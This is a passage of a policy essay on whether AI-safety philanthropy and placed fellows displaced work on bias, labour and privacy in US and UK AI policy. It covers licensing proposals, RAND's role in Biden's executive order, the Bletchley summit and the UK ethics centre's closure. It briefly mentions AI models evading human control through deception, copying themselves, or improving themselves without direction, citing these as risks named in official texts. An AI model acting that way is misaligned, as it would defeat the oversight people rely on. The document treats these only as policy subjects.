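There is much less evidence about what the fellows did with their access. Two of the six spent most of their time on biotechnology and the chip law, according to their offices. The most interesting case is a fellow who had recently left OpenAI and worked for Senator Blumenthal, who wanted to license companies like OpenAI. Blumenthal's office wouldn't discuss the case, but congressional offices normally refuse to comment on an aide's work, so the refusal doesn't show what the fellow did there.

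All three of Schumer's lieutenants had Horizon fellows, which looks suspicious. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices, and the pattern could have arisen without such direction. People who want to work on AI law will apply to the senators writing it, and those senators have the most use for the help. The 2022 recruitment document doesn't settle the question either, because it is about who entered the program, not where they went.

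Two ethics specialists raised objections that did not depend on the fellows' beliefs. Tim Stretton of POGO said fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain, and he thought Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic gave it such a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had paid for congressional foreign policy experts through an arm's-length foundation. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. Skaggs's point still holds, because an office should know who pays its staff even when the payer wants nothing for itself.

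### The licensing proposal

The critics' main example of a bad policy from this network was licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to develop advanced AI.

On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was not a RAND report. He asked the recipients to keep both the document and his authorship off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed to Politico that Alstott had sent the email and said Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it wasn't final.

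This is probably the best evidence that someone in the network tried to put a particular measure on Congress's agenda, since the figure of 40 comes from Alstott himself. But he worked at a think tank and wasn't a Horizon fellow. He could reach staff in both parties without a placement, so anyone who looks only at fellows will miss people like him. The email also doesn't show which staff received the proposal or whether any of them used it.

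RAND's written testimony was more cautious. In June, Matheny (2023) asked the House Science Committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* to make companies report any training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). He didn't mention licenses in that testimony, although Politico reported that he recommended them to the committee and in the Washington Post.

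Alstott asked for more when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposed an independent assessment of any model above the same threshold, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Models that failed could be held back until their developers fixed the problems. This was more or less a license requirement, though he didn't call it one, because a company couldn't release its product without passing a government-mandated review. His other five recommendations covered large computing clusters, the theft of models, the sharing of safety information and the sale of synthetic DNA, and none of the six addressed bias, jobs or surveillance.

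Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is unusually direct evidence that the testimony affected a senator, though "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

Other groups that received Open Philanthropy money also supported licensing. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had supported in 2020, advocated it. In a commentary on the Senate plan, CSET noted that its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

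The Senate plan came from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who released a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office begins with licensing. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

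The licensing plan therefore covered the technology that Buolamwini and Gebru had become known for testing. The rest of the page addressed more of their concerns. The plan would let people sue AI companies that violated their privacy or civil rights. Companies that used AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them a human review, much as the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had recommended a year earlier. The oversight body would report on AI's effects on employment, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent industry capture.

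Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow, and licensing was the policy Alstott was promoting, yet the framework covered present harms and didn't mention extinction. If the network had pushed present harms off the agenda, this is one place they should be missing. A critic could answer that promises are easy to make and that the real competition comes later, when senators decide which ones to fight for. That may be right, but showing it would take evidence about those later decisions.

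It's also uncertain where Blumenthal and Hawley got the idea. Nobody has shown that their aides were among Alstott's 40. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for a licensing agency at a hearing of the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. That request, made on live television, is at least as good an explanation as a document that its author wanted off the internet.

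### Whom a license would help

Raji objected to licensing because only some companies could meet the requirements. A license, she told Politico, "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who could do "risky" work would favor today's leading companies. Levine replied that rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would impose costs specifically on companies with vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, Levine argued, because they build less dangerous systems and wouldn't have to comply.

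The network's favorite companies disagreed about licenses. Altman wanted them, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners".

Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a license costs $5 million a year. A leading company that spends $1 billion a year on its models would pay an extra 0.5%. A start-up that stays below the threshold would pay nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger that spends $50 million a year and wants to cross the threshold would pay an extra 10%. The license would therefore protect the leaders from the companies trying to catch up with them, which was Raji's concern.

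A lot therefore depends on where the threshold is. Alstott set his at several times the computation used to build any existing system, so at first it would have applied to nobody. Levine's defense fits that proposal well but fits the Blumenthal-Hawley framework badly, because the framework would have required a small company selling facial recognition to police departments to get a license, however little computing power it used. Raji's objection is strongest against the part of the framework that dealt with present harms.

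Congress never enacted the license. By September 2026 several AI safety bills were before it, but none seemed to have enough support to pass (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were by then asking for a vote on a narrower bill that would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, including for loss of control (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The proposal closest to licensing was a draft by Senate negotiators, reported that month, that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

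The entrenchment Raji feared has therefore not come through a federal license. Her worry about attention is harder to dismiss, since senators and their aides can spend months on a bill that fails. The later bill also looks weaker on present harms than the 2023 framework, because it keeps the testing of advanced AI but leaves out the civil rights suits. But senators often split a framework into separate bills, so the narrower text doesn't prove they gave up on the rest.

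### RAND and the executive order

Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Politico's December article traced much of this requirement to RAND, by then an Open Philanthropy grantee. As Cruz later summarized the article's central finding, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting rules.

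DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a summary of the Politico story, said that RAND helped draft the final documents. RAND described a smaller role. Hiday said that RAND conducts research and shares its expertise with policymakers, and by Cruz's account a spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an outside expert's recommendation often arrives as draft text that officials can edit. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", the Washington Examiner reported.

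The texts support the claim that RAND had a real influence. Matheny proposed reporting above 10^26 operations in June, Alstott used the same number in September, and the October order made it the trigger for its own reporting rule. White House staff may have arrived at the figure with other advisers, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because RAND was also sending drafts.

Cruz made a bigger claim in a September 13, 2024 letter to Matheny, writing that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That seems overstated. By Cruz's own description, section 4 made companies send the government their records and safety evaluations. Alstott had wanted an independent assessment that could hold a model back, and the order created no such power. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy, a separate funder, the "charitable arm" of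 Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter is better read as an opponent's list of questions than as the findings of an investigation.

Still, RAND's work on the order is the clearest case of an organization with this funding adding a subject to the government's agenda. Federal officials had to collect reports on the largest models, which they had not done before. But neither Cruz nor the news reports identified anything that RAND's drafts removed from the order, which had separate sections on civil rights and on workers.

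### Cruz's different complaint

Unlike the AI ethics critics, Cruz wanted less regulation of AI. He wrote to Matheny that the order's safety standards were "woke" and that the government would use them to censor speech. One of his footnotes cites an essay by Brian Chen, who criticizes the politics of "AI safety" from the present-harms side. The same footnote cites a remark by Vice President Kamala Harris that AI threatens humanity as a whole as well as individuals, communities and the most vulnerable. Cruz did not use Chen's argument, and his letter offered nothing to critics who wanted stronger protection against biased software.

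The inquiry had begun that July, when Cruz wrote to four agencies about staff they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he pointed out that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks under the order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and he suspected that fellows paid by outside groups had filled the staffing shortfall. He added that agencies don't have to report these assignments to OPM. The executive branch therefore has a gap in its records like the one POGO found in Congress, and outsiders can't easily count the people involved.

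Cruz gave two examples of outside money, and only one concerned catastrophic risk. He cited a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and in the Defense and Commerce Departments. He also cited Politico's 2022 finding that Eric Schmidt had funded posts for his associates in the White House science office while it was working on "algorithmic discrimination", a phrase Cruz called "alarmist". The same office produced the *Blueprint*. That doesn't make Schmidt's associates responsible for it, but the office was evidently able to put present harms first while it had outside-paid staff.

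### Chip export controls

The Washington Examiner found the most specific descriptions of fellows' work in Horizon's own published profiles. One fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls for the Commerce Department, and studied whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

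The newspaper's third case is less certain. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Senators later added the Act to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the Act.

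Many effective altruists favor export controls because they worry about dangerous AI in China. But national security hawks have their own military reasons for wanting the same controls, and the October 2022 restrictions came when Horizon was just starting. A source close to Horizon also told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

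People from the wider network had more to do with the original controls than the fellows did. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny, while working in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, Matheny's old think tank. According to the Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip restrictions. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered the cost, unlike in a Horizon placement.

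Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that his and Matheny's ties to CSET don't mean its donors dictated their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The documents show that an official hired a former colleague whose work he knew, which is common in Washington. A donor who has funded a think tank full of such colleagues can gain influence this way without giving anyone instructions.

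Even if the network deserves all the credit for the chip controls, the controls are a poor example of displacement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't investigate biased hiring software and the House Foreign Affairs Committee doesn't write civil rights law. Work on chips there probably took time from other foreign policy and trade matters.

### Looking for a measure that lost out

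Proving the critics' full charge requires at least one case in which officials dropped or weakened work on a present harm in favor of work on catastrophic risk. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported one. None of the aides and spokespeople they quoted described an office shelving a bill on bias or surveillance, and Raji and Venkatasubramanian spoke in 2023 about what they feared would happen.

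The critics also had some access to Congress. In late September 2023, the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, attended by Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Raji thought the critics were outmatched in money and organization. A single briefing doesn't contradict her, because it gives less access than a fellow has by working in the office every day.

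One later account from inside Congress makes displacement more plausible. In October 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was hiring a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first such aide any House member had recruited directly. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, quoted him as saying that in every other office, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". An aide with that workload can't follow every AI issue, and an expert who arrives with a draft could easily decide which one the aide works on. But Moran was describing how little time his colleagues' staff have, and he didn't say what they had neglected.

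The plan for AI legislation that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024, after their forums, comes closest to a documented loss. Three of the four had hosted Horizon fellows. According to *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024), a summary on a legal blog, the plan made no specific recommendations on algorithmic bias, even in facial recognition and employment. The senators acknowledged that some laws might need updating and that high-risk uses might need more testing and transparency. They were more definite about driverless cars, supporting a federal framework.

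Critics can fairly point to that omission, since it came from the offices Politico had identified and concerned the subject they had said would suffer. But the plan needed the agreement of two Republicans, and Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, would soon call algorithmic discrimination an alarmist phrase. Proposals on bias might have failed in that group even without the fellows. An earlier draft containing such proposals, or an aide's account of why they were removed, would help distinguish the fellows' influence from the need for Republican agreement.

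## The British case: the 2023 summit, the safety institute and the bodies beside them

Britain comes closer than Washington to providing the missing example of concern about catastrophe displacing work on present harms. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a team that came to specialize in the dangers of the most advanced AI models, and it held an international summit on the same subject. It also closed two advisory boards, one of which advised on efforts to make public-sector software fairer and more open.

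### Who advised the government

The team began in the spring of 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair from June was Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist who had recently written in the FT's magazine about the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI". It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on September 7.

In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers. Three were senior national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had signed both of that spring's public warnings about AI. Paul Christiano worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Matt Clifford was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was to advise on AI in public services.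 None of the seven came from a trade union or a civil rights group.

The taskforce's partners had closer links to safety philanthropy. They included ARC Evals, which tests models for catastrophic risks, as well as Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND. Open Philanthropy had funded all four, in ARC Evals' case through its parent organization. The taskforce's contacts at RAND included Jeff Alstott, who had sent Congress the licensing proposal that spring. Another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, was to design tests for social harms.

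However, these links don't amount to a British version of Horizon. The taskforce mostly recruited researchers into a government department, under the department's conflict-of-interest rules. The taskforce's report described only two people as on secondment, the closest arrangement to a Horizon placement. They were the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, who came to work on social harms.

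Hogarth also had few people to choose from. When he arrived, the department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI. Many of the people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities worked at safety nonprofits and AI companies, so a government that wanted such tests would have hired from those organizations whether or not it worried about human extinction.

It's harder to say who made Sunak want the tests. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited him in Downing Street in May 2023. They could have made him worried without help from any grantee.

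### The agenda at Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in early November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four roundtables on risk. Three covered misuse (including biological and cyber attacks), unpredictable leaps in AI's abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. Four more were about what companies, governments and scientists should do.

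The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) are less lopsided than the program. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired the session on society, reported that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Her group wanted governments to apply existing laws. The group on national policy agreed that governments should deal with both existing and emerging risks. The group on loss of control concluded that current models did not pose an existential risk, though it thought a pause in some frontier development might be suitable.

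So present harms were on the agenda but had a smaller share of it. More than 100 organizations and individuals thought that share far too small. Two days before the summit, they called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak coordinated by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* quotes the letter's examples of harms people already faced: "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for loans, and police use of discredited software to predict crime.

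The letter complained that the summit concentrated on "remote" risks, and that the people AI affects most had little part in it while the companies building frontier models helped shape the rules. The second complaint is easier to substantiate. The government limited the summit to around 100 participants, and its partners for four official preliminary events were three research bodies and techUK, an industry association. None was a union or a rights group, although the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil society organizations.

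Some of the critics did attend the summit. Deborah Raji, the Algorithmic Justice League, AI Now and Schaake were among those who signed a joint statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*, which called for priority to be given to regulating established harms. The signatories asked for enforcement of existing law, mandatory independent testing and a means of redress, and argued that such measures were "critical groundwork" for addressing any later risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so at least one safety-side organization saw no conflict between its own concerns and stronger protection against present harms.

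### Why the organizers left bias to others

The UK government anticipated the complaint in its introduction to the summit. It said it didn't mean to minimize misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own. It cited the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and its own March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. By this reasoning, a summit on catastrophic misuse would fill a gap rather than duplicate existing work on problems such as bias.

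That division of labor is sensible if the other bodies are doing their part, and internationally they were. Britain helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights (Opinio Juris, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025) and signed it in September 2024. The convention, the first treaty on AI, deals with the subjects the open letter accused the summit of neglecting.

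The domestic half of the argument is weaker. The white paper gave existing regulators a set of principles, including fairness, but no new powers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* lists Allan Nixon, a former special adviser to the prime minister, among those who found the summit's scope too narrow, so the objection was not confined to campaigners.

Sunak's attention was probably the scarcest resource involved, and he gave it to frontier AI. He wanted Britain to lead the world on AI, so it seems unlikely that he would have held a summit on hiring software instead. The summit could more plausibly have taken civil servants' time away from bias, because some of them were already working on it.

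### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Those civil servants worked at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had created in 2018. One of its main projects was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe the software they use to make decisions about people. The centre's advisory board included Rumman Chowdhury, who studies algorithmic bias, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who missed the board's last two meetings.

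The minutes of the board's final meeting, on September 5, 2023, are the most direct evidence of displacement in either country. Staff of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) reported that other parts of government had called on their expertise because of the "increased emphasis on AI safety". They explained that the taskforce and the summit used "safety" to mean long-term frontier risks, although the summit's introduction defined it much more broadly, to include psychological and economic harm. The board worried about staffing during the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" and wanted to keep up momentum on algorithmic transparency. Members also told a visiting minister they were concerned about support for the centre amid competing priorities.

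The minutes record insiders describing, at the time, the mechanism that the AI ethics critics had predicted. They also show its limits, because only one of the five extra jobs staff listed, supporting the summit, was clearly about catastrophic risk. The others were preparing a reply to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models, running a £1 million annual prize, working on AI skills, and helping with a response to a review of Britain's computing capacity. Most of these would have come with any surge of interest in AI.

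The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not report dropping any of its fairness work either. According to its earlier minutes, in June it was working on the transparency standard, a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI, and tools for checking AI systems. All three were still under way in September, when the bias competition was about to open. The board had been particularly worried about the transparency standard, which was voluntary. In February 2024 the government said it would require central departments to use it. Staff may well have lost months to the summit, but the project ended up with more official backing than before.

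The board closed on September 9, two days after the taskforce took its new name. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government made no announcement. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose (2023), told Parliament that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the centre would draw on a wider pool of experts. Although the fixed terms explain when the members left, they do not explain why ministers appointed no replacements.

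A former senior official told The Record that the centre had expected to become independent of government, perhaps with legal powers, but that by the time it was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing." A board member was disappointed that the March 2023 white paper hadn't promoted the transparency standard. Both problems predate the summit. The taskforce may have ended ministers' interest in the board, but they already had little.

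The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report that by the end of October it had recruited Chowdhury, a member of the board, to evaluate the social harms of frontier models.

### The AI Council

The closure of the other board, the AI Council, which had advised ministers since 2019, is weaker evidence for the critics. The Council covered defense, skills and regulation as well as data ethics, and its members included people from BT, DeepMind and the health service, so it had never been mainly a voice for people harmed by AI. According to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), members served terms of up to three years, and the March 2023 white paper had already promised to review the Council's role. A month later, the Council heard about the taskforce's £100 million at a meeting where members offered the taskforce their support (AI Council, 2023).

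In June officials told the Council that a looser group of experts, whom the department could consult as needed, would replace it. At the end of October the minister Paul Scully (2023) still said, in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, that the department "will be establishing" the group. So for several months around the summit, neither standing board was in place to object to the government's priorities. That made the open letter's complaint about access more serious, whatever the reason for the closures.

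### Where the money went

The taskforce's initial funding was £100 million, ten times the £10 million that the government promised regulators in February 2024 to build up their AI skills. Yet the government had said regulators would handle bias and other present harms.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because regulators already had budgets and investigators, while the taskforce started with almost no staff and needed expensive specialists and computing power. Still, £10 million shared among many regulators did little to show that the government was handling present harms well.

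The history of the £100 million also complicates the charge. Ministers announced the money in April 2023 for a taskforce meant to help Britain build and adopt large models. In June, the ethics centre was still helping the taskforce plan trials in public services. So when the taskforce turned to catastrophic risk, it redirected money that the government had set aside for developing and using AI. Nobody has shown that regulators or the ethics centre would otherwise have received any of it.

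### The institute drops bias

In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its published remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. Critics had suspected the institute's founders of ignoring bias, but the remit included it.

The Labour government elected in 2024 dropped bias as a focus when it renamed the body the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech either. Fraud and child sexual abuse, like bias, are present harms, so the government was choosing among present harms as well as between present harms and catastrophic risks.

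Governments have seldom said so plainly that a body working on AI risk will not work on bias, and critics can reasonably count this as a loss. It is much less clear that safety philanthropy caused the change. The institute had combined the two subjects on paper for more than a year. The change came three days after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and the pairing of bias with free speech resembles Senator Cruz's complaints more than anything from the safety side. No public document shows that Washington asked for the change. British ministers also had their own reason for it, since they were promoting AI as a source of growth and "security" frightened investors less than "safety" did.

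The ethics centre was disappearing at about the same time. In February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* linked the new name to helping organizations adopt AI and to economic growth. The minister Ian Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told Parliament that the unit had about 33 full-time staff in the spring of 2024 and no longer existed as a separate directorate. In *Innovation*, Murray (2025) explained that its work on algorithmic transparency went to the Government Digital Service and its work on checking AI systems went to the AI Opportunities Unit. The push for economic growth seems to have displaced the ethics unit, since much of its work went to teams whose main job was to get more people using AI.

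That summer, nearly two years after the ethics board had closed, the department regained some advice on present harms when it began recruiting a panel on responsible AI in the public sector (DSIT, 2025).

### Paris, Delhi and the return of catastrophic risk

The summits that followed Bletchley moved away from its agenda. Seoul kept safety at the center in May 2024, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to jobs, AI in the public interest and investment. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the closing declaration, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security. The themes of India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, were "people, planet and progress". The later hosts brought back some of what the open letter had asked for, but they also did a great deal to promote the AI industry.

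Catastrophic risk returned to the top of the British government's AI agenda in 2026. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, dissolved the science and technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to reach an agreement on controlling AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

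In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the institute now has more than 100 technical experts and helps develop standards for testing AI. *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) lists another £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defense projects and £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs. The difference in scale is large, even considering that laboratories cost more than labor economists. But the jobs money is a new commitment, made in the same package as the security money.

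### Whether laws on present harms followed

Protecting people from biased or intrusive software depends more on law than on spending, and Britain has done little to legislate for it. Narayan's best example is a ban on using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organizations more freedom to make fully automated decisions about people, subject to some safeguards. In August 2026 ministers were seeking views on whether employers should have to consult staff before introducing surveillance tools, according to TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*. The TUC had made algorithmic management central to its complaint three years earlier.

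In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the law on AI harms "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulators. The committee wanted new legislation, with protection against discrimination and a route to redress. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also sponsored a proposed ban on superintelligent AI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support that ban, and that the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach.

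Sobel evidently has time for both worries, but he has struggled to get ministers to legislate on either. If the safety side had captured British policy, the government's refusal to ban superintelligence would be hard to explain, since a ban is about the most that anyone worried about extinction could ask for. The safety side has won an institute, money and the prime minister's attention, but no law restricting the most powerful models.

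The people pressing for rules on present harms now mostly blame the government's focus on economic growth instead. Sobel's committee wrote that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on national security. The Open Rights Group, which had helped coordinate the 2023 letter, reached a similar view in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (September 2026). It found that the state's adoption of AI appeared to be "principally motivated by improving economic performance and bolstering innovation".

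## What official documents and laws contain

If concern about catastrophe pushed present harms off the agenda, the public documents that governments wrote after the spring of 2023 should contain little about bias, work and privacy. The largest of these documents is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. RAND helped draft part of it.

### The tasks in Biden's executive order

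The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), number 14110, opens by listing dangers: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. Four of its eight principles cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The opening list doesn't mention extinction. Loss of human control appears in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

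Most of the order is a list of jobs for federal agencies. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, splits it into 150 requirements. It counts 23 (15%) on safety testing, cybersecurity and infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another 21 (14%) on hiring AI specialists into government. The paper links the safety tasks to rising concern in recent policy debates about long-term security risks, "particularly bioweapons risk". That supports the claim that someone had added the subject to the agenda.

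Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker lists 30 requirements in the order's safety section, 36 on innovation, 14 on civil rights and 6 on workers. Safety got about twice as many requirements as civil rights and five times as many as workers, which looks like good evidence for the AI ethics critics.

But much of the safety section has little to do with catastrophe. Nine of its 30 requirements are about infrastructure and cybersecurity, including a Treasury report on how banks should handle AI-related cyber risks. Four are about labeling and detecting AI-made content, partly to stop fake intimate images of real people, which are a present harm. Three more cover federal data and military use. The remaining 14, the same number as for civil rights, consist of eight on testing and reporting for AI models and six on weapons of mass destruction. Moving a few requirements in or out of that group would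 still leave it at around a tenth of the order.

Totals also depend on how finely the counter slices. Stanford found 11 requirements on immigration where Public Citizen's *EO on AI*, a task list from a consumer advocacy group, has three. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, put the total at "more than 100 specific actions". Public Citizen's list comes to 112:

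| Subject of the section | Tasks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 28 | 25% | Make companies report on the largest models |
| Government's own use of AI | 26 | 23% | Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency |
| Innovation and competition | 18 | 16% | Speed up visas for AI specialists |
| Civil rights | 12 | 11% | Issue guidance on software that screens tenants |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 10 | 9% | Plan for AI in health care |
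| Leadership abroad | 7 | 6% | Plan for international AI standards |
| Workers | 5 | 4% | Publish good practices for employers |
| Privacy | 5 | 4% | Review the personal data that agencies buy |
| Carrying out the order | 1 | 1% | Set up a White House AI council |

The four sections on civil rights, consumers, workers and privacy together contain 32 tasks, slightly more than the safety and security section. Some of the 32 aren't about harm, such as one that has the communications regulator study how AI could manage radio spectrum, and some of the safety tasks aren't about catastrophe. Still, the order gave present harms a substantial place, although very few of the tasks concerned workers.

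Safety does better when priority is measured by deadlines. Stanford HAI found that 90% of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% each for workers and privacy. Its earlier research on AI orders found that agencies carry out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them.

Stanford HAI's tracker, last updated in June 2024, shows no sign that officials neglected civil rights work to put safety first. By then, 12 deadlines in the safety section had passed, and the researchers could verify that agencies had finished 7 of those tasks. The figure was 4 out of 5 for civil rights and 2 out of 3 for workers. The Labor Department also issued its guidance on discrimination in AI hiring six months early. However, these numbers are small, and a meeting on civil rights is easier to arrange than a new screening system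 for synthetic DNA.

### Who had to obey

Counting the order's instructions gives an instruction to hold a meeting the same weight as an instruction to make companies hand over test results. The critics could reasonably say that the order should be judged by its enforceable parts.

The safety section contained the order's binding requirements for private companies. A law firm's note on JD Supra listed the reporting rules for developers among its "most notable, and binding" provisions. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had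 run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, hack, or copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

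None of these rules set a standard of conduct. A company that reported alarming test results had met its obligation.

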